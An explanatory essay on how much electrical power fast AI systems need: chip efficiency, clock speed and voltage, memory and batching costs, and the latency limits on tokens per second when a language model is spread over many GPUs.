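# Energy, heat and speed: how much power fast AI systems need, and whether power limits their growth

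## What does it mean for an AI system to run fast?

An AI system is a program that runs on electronic chips. Each step of the program uses electrical energy, nearly all of which leaves the chips as heat. Running the same program faster means taking more steps per second, so a faster system uses more energy per second and produces more heat to carry away. How much more depends on the chip, the program, and the definition of "fast".

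### Units and terms

Physicists measure energy in joules. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule, and the kilowatt-hour on a household bill is 3.6 million joules. Power is energy per second, and one watt is one joule per second. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Because energy use also depends on time, a chip that draws twice the power of another but finishes the same job in a third of the time uses less energy.

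AI chips mostly multiply and add numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is how many a chip does per second. Energy efficiency is measured in FLOP per joule, which equals FLOP/s per watt. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, use this measure to ask how much more efficient chips made with CMOS, the standard silicon technology, can become.

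The AI systems that matter most for this subject are language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to text. During training, the developer's chips process an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights until the model predicts that text well. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer a question or do a job. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that a leading model uses between 1e11 and 1e12 FLOP per token (100 billion to 1 trillion arithmetic operations).

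### Three meanings of "faster"

"Faster AI" may mean that one copy of a system thinks faster. This is its serial speed, measured in tokens per second per user. The speed is called serial because each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model cannot start on the hundredth token until it has the ninety-ninth.

They may instead mean that more copies work at once. A thousand copies that each write 50 tokens per second have a total output, or throughput, of 50,000 tokens per second. Throughput is easier to increase than the speed of each copy, because a company can install more chips. But higher throughput does not shorten a chain of reasoning in which every step needs the result of the last. A thousand copies can try a thousand different proofs of a theorem in an afternoon, but if the only proof that works takes one copy a month of dependent steps, finding it will still take a month.

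People who call AI fast may also mean that it improves quickly from year to year. A new model can solve problems that its predecessor could not, while writing the same number of tokens per second. This progress comes from better algorithms, more data, more experiments and more computation, and energy matters mostly for the last two. If AI systems do a growing part of AI research, then their serial speed and their number both affect the rate of progress, but a limit on one of these three quantities need not limit the others.

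### The power budget

For serial speed and throughput, a single identity holds the accounts together:

power = number of copies × steps per second per copy × energy per step

Suppose that generating a token takes one joule and that a site has one megawatt of power. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so the site can generate a million tokens per second. Its operator can run 1,000 copies of a model at 1,000 tokens per second each, or 100,000 copies at 10 each. In theory, the operator could use the whole megawatt to run one copy at a million tokens per second, but no chip on sale could run a large model at close to that speed.

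The identity is true by definition, so the disputes are about its last term, the energy per token. The example assumes that a token takes one joule at any speed, but on real machines, speeding up each copy beyond a certain point raises the energy per token. The thousand fast copies would then need more than a megawatt, or the operator would have to run fewer of them. If engineers instead cut the energy per token tenfold, the same megawatt could run ten times as many copies, or the same number ten times as fast if the chips can run at that speed.

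Chip makers now advertise in nearly these terms. NVIDIA's datasheet for Vera Rubin, its newest system, plots tokens per second per megawatt (throughput for a given power) against tokens per second per user (serial speed). A million tokens per second per megawatt equals one joule per token. The chart's scale runs to five million, or a fifth of a joule per token, and the speeds run to 450 tokens per second per user. When NVIDIA described Rubin to engineers this August, it also presented the chip's headline figures for a whole 100 MW site, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

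### A reference chip

The H100 is the usual example of an AI chip. It is a graphics processor (GPU), a type of chip first used for video games that now does most AI work. NVIDIA introduced it in 2022, so it is no longer among the most advanced chips, but researchers have written so much about it that its figures are useful for comparison.

NVIDIA rates the H100's thermal design power, the heat that a data centre's cooling must be able to remove from the chip, at up to 700 W. The company advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", which lets the chip skip multiplications when enough of the weights are zero. Without sparsity the rate is half that, and Ho and colleagues use 989.4 trillion, or about 1e15 FLOP/s. Dividing this by 700 W gives 1.4e12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, Erdil's 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP per token would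 take between 0.07 and 0.7 joules. Chips rarely reach their advertised rate, and the rest of the data centre needs power too, so one joule per token is a reasonable round number for a large model.

The chips that followed the H100 draw much more power. A chart in *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), by the Japanese banking group MUFG, shows the rated power of NVIDIA's chips rising from 400 W for the A100, which came before the H100, to 1,200 W for the B200, 1,400 W for the B300 and 2,300 W for Rubin. The Rubin figure is not quite settled. NVIDIA's datasheet assumes 1,800 W per chip in some of its comparisons, and the higher number comes from an unofficial source, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. The same article gives a projected 1,700 W for the main rival, AMD's MI455X, which launched in July 2026 without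 a rated power on its product page. The last column of the table is the ratio of the two before it.

| Chip | Rated power | 16-bit FLOP/s, without sparsity | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1e15 | 1.4e12 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 1,800 to 2,300 W | 4e15 | 1.7e12 to 2.2e12 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | about 1,700 W (projected) | 5e15 | about 2.9e12 |

On this like-for-like measure, four years of engineering have improved efficiency by a factor of about two at best. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 largely because it draws about three times the power. It gains more efficiency from computing with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but take much less energy to multiply. At that precision it reaches 35e15 FLOP/s without sparsity, which at 2,300 W is about 1.5e13 FLOP per joule, or about eleven times the H100's 16-bit figure. Memory, networking and software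 also affect energy use, so energy per token can fall faster than energy per FLOP. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that in early tests on the language model DeepSeek R1, Rubin delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200, the NVIDIA system one generation older.

Not every new AI chip gives off more heat than earlier ones. OpenAI has designed a chip called Jalapeño, used only for inference and rated at 700 W. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, it delivered 1.5 to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of the two NVIDIA systems it was compared with. OpenAI does not expect volume production before 2027.

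A chip also needs processors to supply it with data, a network and cooling. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100 MW site, which comes to 2,500 W per chip with everything included. If each chip drew its full 2,300 W around the clock, only 200 W would be left for everything else, so NVIDIA probably expects the chips to run below their full rating most of the time.

### Why people expect very fast machine minds

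In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the speeds of neurons and microprocessors. A neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, while a microprocessor runs at roughly 2 billion cycles per second, ten million times faster. He concludes that anything the brain does in under a second can take at most a hundred or so sequential operations, so the brain has to do many things in parallel. A machine that could match the brain's parallel work and also run long sequences quickly would have an advantage that no amount of human effort could make up.

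Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a more cautious version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that a machine needs a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to match a single neural spike. Transistors switch billions of times per second and fast neurons fire about a hundred times, so the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, presents this calculation as a lower bound on what physics permits, not as an estimate of what a full simulation of a neuron would take. The essayist Gwern argues in *LLMs can be faster* that future systems might end up much faster than people even if they never become much more intelligent.

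Erdil's essay disputes the inference from fast components to fast thought. A GPU's clock ticks about once per nanosecond, but the operations a language model needs take much longer. On an A100, fetching a number from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks. The basic operation of a language model is matrix multiplication, in which the chip combines a table of weights with its input. The smallest possible multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on this chip, and one large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100. A typical model has around 100 layers with two such multiplications each, and they have to happen in order. Two hundred steps of 100 microseconds make 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second. The chip can serve many users at once, but each still waits 20 milliseconds for the next token.

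That was in January 2024, and the range of speeds on NVIDIA's current charts shows that 50 tokens per second was not a fixed limit. But the argument still holds that clock rate does not translate into speed of thought. Finding out how fast a model runs requires counting the steps that depend on each other and timing them. This count does not favour the brain. At 50 tokens per second a model performs 10,000 matrix multiplications in sequence every second, against Bostrom's hundred or so operations for a brain, although there is no reason to think that the two kinds of step do equal work. Erdil and the book are to some extent answering different questions, since he describes language models on today's GPUs and the book describes what transistors could do in a machine nobody has designed yet.

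Neither comparison includes a term for energy. The usual objection is that even if transistors can switch a billion times per second, a mind made of them would need more electricity than anyone can supply. Stiefel and Coggan (2023) give the strongest published version in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They begin with the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kW and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Scaling up to a human brain and correcting for the slowness, they conclude that computers are 2.7e13 times less efficient than brains. (They seem to have made an error of a factor of four, which makes no difference at this scale.) They multiply that ratio by the 12 W they assume a brain uses, and by a further factor of 3 for superiority over humans,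 to get 9.7e14 W. This is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, and it is their optimistic case, in which the machine has to outdo only one person. To outdo all eight billion, they estimate it would need 7.8e24 W.

Almost everything here depends on the efficiency ratio. Stiefel and Coggan took it from a simulation that tracks the biology of individual cells, but simulating a brain's biology can take far more energy than doing the same task directly. They anticipate this objection and answer that a machine must do as much computation as the brain whatever its method, and that even a thousandfold saving from leaving out biological detail would not make the machine efficient enough. But the amount of computation the brain does is in doubt. Erdil estimates it at around 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 W, which an H100 matches on 700 W, so his ratio is 35. The two estimates are almost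 twelve orders of magnitude apart. The disagreement over the power budget is entirely about how much energy each step takes and how many steps a thought requires.

So the reply cannot be accepted or dismissed as it stands. It also conflates whether energy limits how fast a single system can think with whether energy limits how fast AI as a whole improves. The answers could easily differ. A machine that thinks ten thousand times faster than a person might be possible but use so much power that only a few could run at once. Physics might also limit every copy to a modest speed while AI kept improving quickly through better algorithms and more copies.

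## Why does a chip use more power when it runs faster?

Because of how transistors switch, the energy a chip uses per step depends on how fast it runs. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Its output runs along a wire to the inputs of other transistors, and the wire and those inputs hold electric charge. The chip charges them from the power supply to turn a 0 into a 1, and drains the charge to ground to turn the 1 back into a 0. Their capacitance, written C, is the charge they hold per volt.

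### The switching-power formula

Filling a capacitance C to the supply voltage V takes a charge of CV. The supply delivers that charge at voltage V, so it provides an energy of CV². Half of this energy is stored in the wire and the inputs, and the other half becomes heat in the transistor that the charge flowed through. When the 1 turns back into a 0, the stored half becomes heat as well. Switching from 0 to 1 and back therefore uses CV², or ½CV² per switch, which is the form that Ho and colleagues use. The energy doesn't depend on the transistor's resistance, so a transistor with lower resistance fills the wire sooner but turns just as much energy into heat.

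Wires on today's chips have a capacitance of about 2e-12 farads per centimetre, according to the same paper. At 0.8 V, switching a wire one centimetre long takes ½ × 2e-12 × 0.8², or 6.4e-13 joules. This is close to the paper's separate figure of 6e-13 joules for sending one bit across a chip.

A chip's clock is a regular pulse that keeps its parts in step. If the clock ticks f times per second, and on each tick a fraction a of the chip's total capacitance makes a round trip, the switching power is

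P = a C V² f

Designers fix the capacitance, C, when they lay out the chip. Much of it comes from the wires, because a centimetre of wire has about the same capacitance even as transistors shrink. The activity, a, depends on the program, and Ho and colleagues put it at around 10% for practical devices. Higher activity raises the chip's power draw. *The 1/W Law* (2026) cites measurements of an H100 that drew about 300 W when serving one language-model request and about 600 W when serving 128 at once.

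Running a chip faster takes more energy per job because the voltage V has to rise with the frequency f. If V could stay fixed, doubling f would double the power but halve the time, so the job would use the same amount of energy.

### Why a higher clock needs a higher voltage

Between two ticks of the clock, a signal has to pass through a chain of transistors, each of which charges the next. If the clock ticks before the slowest chain has finished, the chip stores a wrong result. The transistors must pass more current to finish sooner, and that current depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, the level at which a transistor properly turns on. Raising the supply voltage therefore raises the highest clock speed at which the chip computes correctly.

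In the simplest approximation, voltage has to rise in proportion to clock speed. Power is proportional to V²f, so it grows as f³. Energy per operation is power divided by speed, so it grows as f². A chip that runs twice as fast on twice the voltage would therefore draw 2² × 2 = 8 times the power and use 4 times the energy per operation. An operator with a fixed power budget could run only an eighth as many chips at this speed, and their total output would fall to a quarter.

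A chip that runs slower can use a lower voltage, which reduces the energy per operation. Suppose a chip runs at half speed and its voltage falls from 0.8 to 0.6 V. (With a threshold near 0.4 V, that drop halves the margin that drives the current, so half speed is about right.) The energy per operation falls to (0.6/0.8)², or 56%, of its original value, and the power falls to half of that, 28%. Two such chips together match the original's output using 56% of its power, if the work can be split between them.

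| Case | Clock | Voltage | Power | Time for the job | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal doubling | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Half speed, 0.8 to 0.6 V | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Half speed, same voltage | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The last row matters as much as the others. Slowing the clock saves energy on each operation only if the voltage comes down too.

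### What stops the saving at the slow end

A transistor that is switched off still lets a little current through. This leakage continues whether or not the chip does any work, so a slower chip loses more energy to it per operation. Ho and colleagues show that its size is uncertain. At a typical reported leakage, the H100's 80 billion transistors would together lose 520 W, most of the chip's 700 W rating. Yet in a 2014 measurement they cite, leakage made up less than 2% of a processor's energy use.

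Let P₀ be all the power that the chip draws regardless of its clock, and let the switching power follow the ideal cubic law, kf³, where k is a constant. The energy per tick is the total power divided by f:

E = P₀/f + kf²

As the clock speed rises, the first term falls and the second grows. Their sum is smallest at the minimum-energy point, where 2kf³ = P₀ and the switching power is therefore half of P₀. Above this speed the chip uses more energy because it needs a higher voltage, and below it the chip uses more because it draws standing power for longer.

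Real chips also have a lowest workable voltage, below which small differences between transistors cause errors and on-chip memory stops holding its bits reliably. *Going green* (Schoonhoven, Veenboer and colleagues, 2022) reports the voltage of an A100 at each clock setting. It stayed flat up to about 1,025 MHz, 72% of the peak clock, and then climbed ever more steeply. Below that speed, slowing the clock no longer lowers V², so each task uses just as much switching energy and the chip draws standing power for longer. The paper's model put the A100's minimum-energy clock at 985 MHz, close to where the voltage starts to rise.

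This makes the cubic law a poor description of a whole chip. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, measured four NVIDIA chips, from the A40 to the H200, on molecular simulations and a stress test. Power rose in a straight line up to a transition clock fₜ, and above it an extra term appeared that grew with the square of the excess, a₂(f − fₜ)². For a program whose speed follows the clock, minimising energy with this formula gives

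f* = √(fₜ² + P₀/a₂)

(The paper gives a shorter approximation, √(P₀/a₂), which is accurate only when fₜ is small by comparison.) The formula implies that the best clock rate rises with the standing power, so an operator who counts the power drawn by the fans, processors and power supplies around a GPU should run it faster than one who counts only the GPU's own power.

The setting that uses the least energy has not always been in the middle of the range. On NVIDIA's Fermi chips of around 2010, almost every program used the least energy at the lowest available voltage and clock speed, according to *A Survey and Measurement Study of GPU DVFS on Energy Conservation* (2016).

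### Dennard scaling and the end of rising clocks

For about thirty years chip makers raised clock speeds without the extra power shown in the table, because transistors were shrinking. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the effects of reducing a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor. Each new generation usually shrinks them to 0.7 times their previous size. The capacitance and voltage each fall to 0.7 times their previous values, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its switching power becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. It also takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, run them 1.4 times as fast, and give off no more heat per square centimetre.

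Dennard scaling requires the threshold voltage to fall along with the supply voltage, but leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt. This did not matter while leakage was tiny, but Ho and colleagues cite estimates that it rose from 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres, which the industry reached in the early 2000s. Forecasters at the time expected leakage to overtake switching power by the end of the decade. Designers avoided this partly by changing the transistor's materials and shape, and partly by no longer lowering the threshold. The supply voltage, which had fallen from 5 V to a little over 1 V, has fallen only slightly since.

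If the voltage stays the same, a transistor that shrinks by the same amount and runs at 1.4 times the clock speed uses about as much power as before (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1) on half the area, so the heat per square centimetre doubles with every generation. Even at an unchanged clock speed, it grows by 40%. In October 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4 and moved to processors with two cores instead. The 3.8 GHz model, released the next month, remained the fastest of the line. Desktop clock speeds have risen by much less than a factor of two in the two decades since.

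Designers instead used the additional transistors for parallel units, for the reason shown by the two half-speed chips. GPUs take this furthest. The H100's top clock is 1.98 GHz, about half that of the 2004 Pentium, but at its advertised rate it completes around 540,000 operations per tick. Most of the growth in computing since the mid-2000s has therefore been in throughput, and work that must be done in strict sequence has gained much less. Efficiency also kept improving, but more slowly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards.

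### Clock and power experiments on AI chips

A GPU's firmware adjusts the clock and the voltage together. By default, it runs the clock as fast as the power and temperature limits allow, as *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains. An operator can override this by locking the clock at a chosen speed, or can set a power cap in watts, which the firmware enforces by slowing the clock. The effect of either setting depends on whether the program keeps the arithmetic units busy.

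Multiplying large matrices, which is most of the work in training, keeps chips busy. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, found that these programs push NVIDIA's B200 against its 1,000 W limit, so the firmware has to lower the clock speed until the power fits. The time a job takes is then its energy divided by the power limit, so using less energy per operation makes the job faster. They wrote a multiplication program that needed 0.6% more clock ticks than NVIDIA's best version but moved less data around the chip. It used 5.6% less energy, which let the chip hold a higher clock speed, and it ran 5.2% faster.

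The last gains in speed take a lot of extra power. On the H100 and H200, *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports large gains in matrix multiplication speed as the power cap rises from 200 to 400 W, but only about 10% per step between 500 and 700 W. On the A100, Schoonhoven and colleagues slowed a matrix multiplication by 27.5% and got 50.9% more operations per joule, while the ideal square law predicts about 90%. A similar slowdown on a smaller card, the RTX A4000, gained only 5.8%, so the trade-off has to be measured for each chip.

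Language models are harder to classify because inference has two phases. The chip first processes all the prompt's tokens together, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Then it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must fetch the model's weights from memory, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

*GreenLLM* (Liu, Zapater and colleagues, 2025) ran the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on A100s at clocks from 210 to 1,410 MHz. Energy use followed a U-shaped curve both when the model read the prompt and when it generated text. Reading the prompt took the least energy at 950 to 1,050 MHz, the same region where Schoonhoven's team had found the voltage starting to rise on this chip. During generation, energy climbed more steeply past about 1,200 MHz, because a faster clock hardly shortened the time per token. On a light load of recorded real chat requests, a fixed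 clock of about 750 MHz used 47% less energy than NVIDIA's default setting.

The largest energy saving claimed for the generating phase comes from a team at the supercomputing centre in Erlangen, Germany. *Rethinking the Energy Bill of Large Language Model Inference*, Fraunhofer IIS's account for a general audience, reports that locking the clock at a lower speed saved up to 32% of the energy used to generate text and reduced throughput by less than 1%, while power caps saved nothing. In the underlying paper, *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) ran five models of about 4 billion parameters on one H200, a chip rated at 700 W, with clocks from 390 to 1,980 MHz and caps from 280 to 700 W.

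The power caps had no effect because the chip never reached them. It drew 150 to 215 W under every cap while generating a short answer to a single request, and throughput varied by less than 2%. Lowering the clock did help, because a faster clock wastes energy without adding speed when the chip is waiting for memory. At 780 MHz, about two fifths of the top setting, the models used 21 to 32% less energy on answers of about 1,000 tokens, and throughput fell by around 1% or less in all but one combination of model and batch size. Raising the clock above 1,590 MHz increased power by about 9% with practically no gain in speed.

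Cutting the clock speed to a fifth reduced the power by a factor of only about 1.5, far less than the cubic law suggests. This is because most of the power the chip draws in this phase does not depend on the clock speed of its arithmetic units.

Memory explains only part of the 32% saving, although Fraunhofer's article gives no other cause. Ma and colleagues used a software mode in which the GPU sits idle between operations until the host processor launches the next one. In their runs with answers of about 1,000 tokens, the GPU was busy less than half of the time. A slower clock stretched each operation into the idle gaps, which accounts for some of the saving. Slowing the clock would save less with software that closes those gaps. The saving also fell below 10% for models with the standard attention mechanism when the GPU handled 16 or more requests at a time with answers of 16,000 tokens.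 Under that load, a 280 W cap did take effect, and it cut throughput by up to 44%. The advice to replace caps with clock locks therefore fits lightly loaded servers best. Caps can save energy when the chip draws enough power to reach them. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which capping cut the energy of running the much larger LLaMA-65B by 22 to 24%, with a 5 to 8% loss of performance.

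Setting a chip's power cap slightly too low can sharply raise the energy used per token. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model on a different chip, running Qwen3.8-27B on two RTX PRO 6000 cards, one request at a time. Each card drew about 420 W when the cap allowed it, and the pair produced 48 tokens per second with the cap at 400, 500 or 600 W. At 300 W the speed fell by a factor of 3.1, and the whole server's energy per token rose to 2.5 times its value at 400 W. This happened because the arithmetic units had become the bottleneck, and the rest of the server kept drawing power for three times as long per token. With four new requests arriving every second, however, the 300 W cap gave the lowest energy per token of any setting.

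Raising the clock speed of today's GPUs would mostly produce more heat and do little to speed up a single answer. To make one copy of a model run faster, engineers have to deliver its weights to the arithmetic units sooner, which also uses energy.

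## What does it cost to make a language model answer faster?

A chip has to fetch a large language model's weights from memory again for every token, because they don't all fit next to the arithmetic units. It reads them one layer at a time, and by the time it reaches the last layer, it has overwritten the first layer's weights.

### The energy of reading the weights

Llama 3 70B, Meta's open model, has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 140 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, and can read it at 3.35 TB per second. The model therefore needs at least two H100s, which together take 21 milliseconds to read all the weights. They must do this for each token, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens per second, however fast the processors do the arithmetic.

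Moving one bit from HBM to the processor takes roughly 5 picojoules (5e-12 joules). At that rate, an H100's memory draws about 134 W when it reads at full speed, a fifth of the chip's rated power. The 140 GB of weights are 1.12e12 bits, so each pass over them uses 5.6 joules. Computing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 1.4e11 FLOP, which uses 0.1 joules at the H100's 1.4e12 FLOP per joule. With one user, the chips use over fifty times as much energy fetching the weights as computing with them.

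Operators avoid most of this energy use by batching requests. If 256 users are waiting for their next token, the chips can fetch each weight once and apply it to all 256 requests. The energy used to read the weights then falls from 5.6 joules per token to about 0.02. Batching does not reduce the energy used for arithmetic, which still takes 0.1 joules per token, so the total drops from 5.7 joules per token to 0.12.

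In the simplest case, sharing does not slow anyone down. The chip can multiply while it reads, and reading takes longer until the batch is quite large. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the batch size at which the two take equally long as

b = (bytes per weight × FLOP/s) / (2 × memory bandwidth)

For an H100 and 16-bit weights, increasing the batch size beyond about 300 makes every user wait longer without further lowering the cost per token.

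Real batches slow down sooner, because each request comes with data that other requests can't use. The model stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far, called the KV cache, and reads them all again to write the next token. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, stores about 360 KB per token. After 100,000 tokens, it reads 36 GB of cache for each new token, which takes 1.4 joules at 5 picojoules per bit. With more than seven such users in a batch, the chips read more cache than weights.

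Contexts of this length are now common. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis collected about 432,000 requests from coding assistants and found a median length of around 96,000 tokens (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026, *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*). Newer designs compress the stored context. DeepSeek-V3, for example, needs only about 60 KB per token.

The estimate of 5.6 joules leaves out the power the chips draw when idle. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Understanding Efficiency*, found that this is about 120 W for an H100. Two H100s that give one user 48 tokens per second therefore use 5 joules per token just by being switched on. Adding the 5.6 joules for reading and arithmetic brings the total to nearly 11. *The 1/W Law* cites 300 W for an H100 serving one request, which would make 12.5 joules per token for the pair, fairly close to this total. Cooling, host processors and power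 conversion use additional energy.

Most of the largest models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion weights, which take up 744 GB at 8 bits each, but it reads only about 42 GB per token, according to *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026). This makes a single user much cheaper to serve, but it also makes small batches less useful, because different users' tokens use different experts. If each token uses a random sixteenth of the experts, sixteen users together use about 64% of them, so each user's share of the reading is only about a third smaller than if that user were served alone. The operator needs batches of hundreds of users to get the full benefit.

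### Why extra chips stop helping

Spreading a model over more chips shortens the time needed to read its weights. Eight chips take an eighth of the time but use the same 5.6 joules for reading, because together they still read each weight only once. But the chips then have to combine their results, and Erdil's paper is largely about the resulting delay.

Suppose N chips share the work. Engineers cut each table of weights into a grid of N tiles, about √N on each side, and give one tile to each chip. Each chip can compute only part of each sum, so groups of √N chips have to add their parts together. If each group forms a ring, adding the parts takes √N − 1 hops from chip to chip, and sending the result around the ring takes another √N − 1. Each hop takes at least about 1 microsecond on NVIDIA's hardware, however short the message. A layer of a standard model has four multiplications that must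 happen one after another, so the chips repeat this exchange four times per layer.

The time per token is then

T = 2D(√N − 1) + R/N

where D is the number of layers × exchanges per layer × delay per hop, and R is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. As N grows, the communication delay rises with its square root, while the reading time falls in proportion. The total is smallest where the derivative, D/√N − R/N², equals zero, which gives

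N = (R/D)^(2/3)

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so D is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds. R is 140 GB divided by 3.35 TB/s, or 41.8 milliseconds. Their ratio is about 131, and the fastest number of chips is about 26. Communication takes 2.6 milliseconds and reading takes 1.6, so a token takes 4.2 milliseconds and the user gets 236 tokens per second. (Erdil's own table has 234.)

| Chips | Communication | Reading | Tokens per second per user | Chip time per token, cheapest = 1 |
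|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (if the model fitted) | 0 ms | 41.8 ms | 24 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 ms | 20.9 ms | 47 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.2 ms | 156 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 221 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 236 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 195 | 7.9 |

The last column shows chip time, which is the number of chips multiplied by the time they are occupied, for a fixed batch size. The fastest setting always uses less than three times the minimum chip time, and 2.6 times in this example. At that setting, D√N equals R/N, so T is 3R/N − 2D. Multiplying by N gives a chip time of 3R − 2DN, compared with a minimum of R.

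Adding chips beyond 26 raises the cost and slows the answer, because it saves less time on reading than it loses on longer rings. This model therefore can't exceed 236 tokens per second on this hardware, however much money or electricity the operator uses. The limit comes from how long chips take to exchange small messages, and energy doesn't appear in the equation. Erdil notes that if these exchanges took no time, an operator could keep quadrupling the speed for every doubling of the cost per token.

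In this model, the shortest time per token for large language models is roughly 3 × D^(2/3) × R^(1/3). Halving the delay per hop therefore cuts the time by 37%, while doubling the memory bandwidth cuts it by about 20%. A language model with many layers is slower than a wide, shallow one of the same size, because each layer adds four exchanges.

### What real networks add

Erdil calls the threefold cost "not realistic" because it comes from a simple model in which the network can carry any amount of data at once. The chips exchange results for every user in the batch, so a larger batch means longer messages. He calculates that, for a model 10,000 numbers wide, a batch of 100 can add 16 microseconds to every exchange. An operator who wants high speed therefore has to shrink the batch, so fewer users share each reading of the weights.

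His full model includes this effect, along with the stored context, mixtures of experts and more careful timings. On NVIDIA's standard software, an exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds however few chips take part, and starting an operation on the chip takes another 4 microseconds. Over Llama 3 70B's 320 exchanges, these two delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, so Llama 3 70B would generate fewer than 290 tokens per second even if reading took no time.

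In the full model, the last part of the speed range is very expensive. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, one of the setups Erdil considers efficient uses 7 H100s to serve 136 users, each at 107 tokens per second, for $0.27 per million tokens. The highest speed the model allows is 189 tokens per second, with 24 H100s serving one user. At the same rent of $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $70 per million tokens. The user gets 1.8 times the speed, but each token takes around 260 times the chip time. At slightly below the maximum speed, an operator could serve more than one user and avoid much of this cost.

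Chip time is only a rough guide to energy, because lightly loaded chips draw less power. If each of the 24 lightly loaded chips draws 300 W and each of the 7 busy ones draws 600 W, as H100s do, energy per token rises from 0.3 joules to 38, a factor of about 130. That is half the increase in chip time. Including the rest of the server, which also draws power while the chips are occupied, would bring the increases in energy and chip time closer together.

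Erdil checked the simple model against speeds recorded in 2024 by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services. The fastest provider on NVIDIA chips served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and the 70B version at about 150, against predicted maxima of 966 and 234. This is only weak support for the model, because a provider trying to keep costs down would run below the maximum anyway. A better test is how speed changes with size. With some assumptions about the shape of models, the theory implies that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. Starting from 400 tokens per second at 8 billion weights, this predicts 135 at 70 billion and 56 at 405 billion, which Erdil found consistent with the leading providers' speeds. Google's measurements on its own chips also fit, with PaLM taking 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion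 weights.

In one case, Erdil's full model could not reproduce the leading provider's combination of price and speed for Llama 3 70B, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil attributes the gap to speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts each draft token with a probability of 80%, drafting five at a time yields about 3.4 tokens per reading of the weights. Erdil calculates that the technique can halve the time per token, which is enough to match the provider. He inferred the provider's use of speculative decoding from the mismatch, and he admits that the provider may instead have faster communication software than he assumed.

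### How engineers raised the limit in 2026

New generations of GPUs had increased this kind of speed only modestly. Erdil estimates that the maximum for Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights rose from 105 tokens per second on NVIDIA's V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. According to Shan and colleagues, memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold per generation, but the delay before the first data arrive has not improved.

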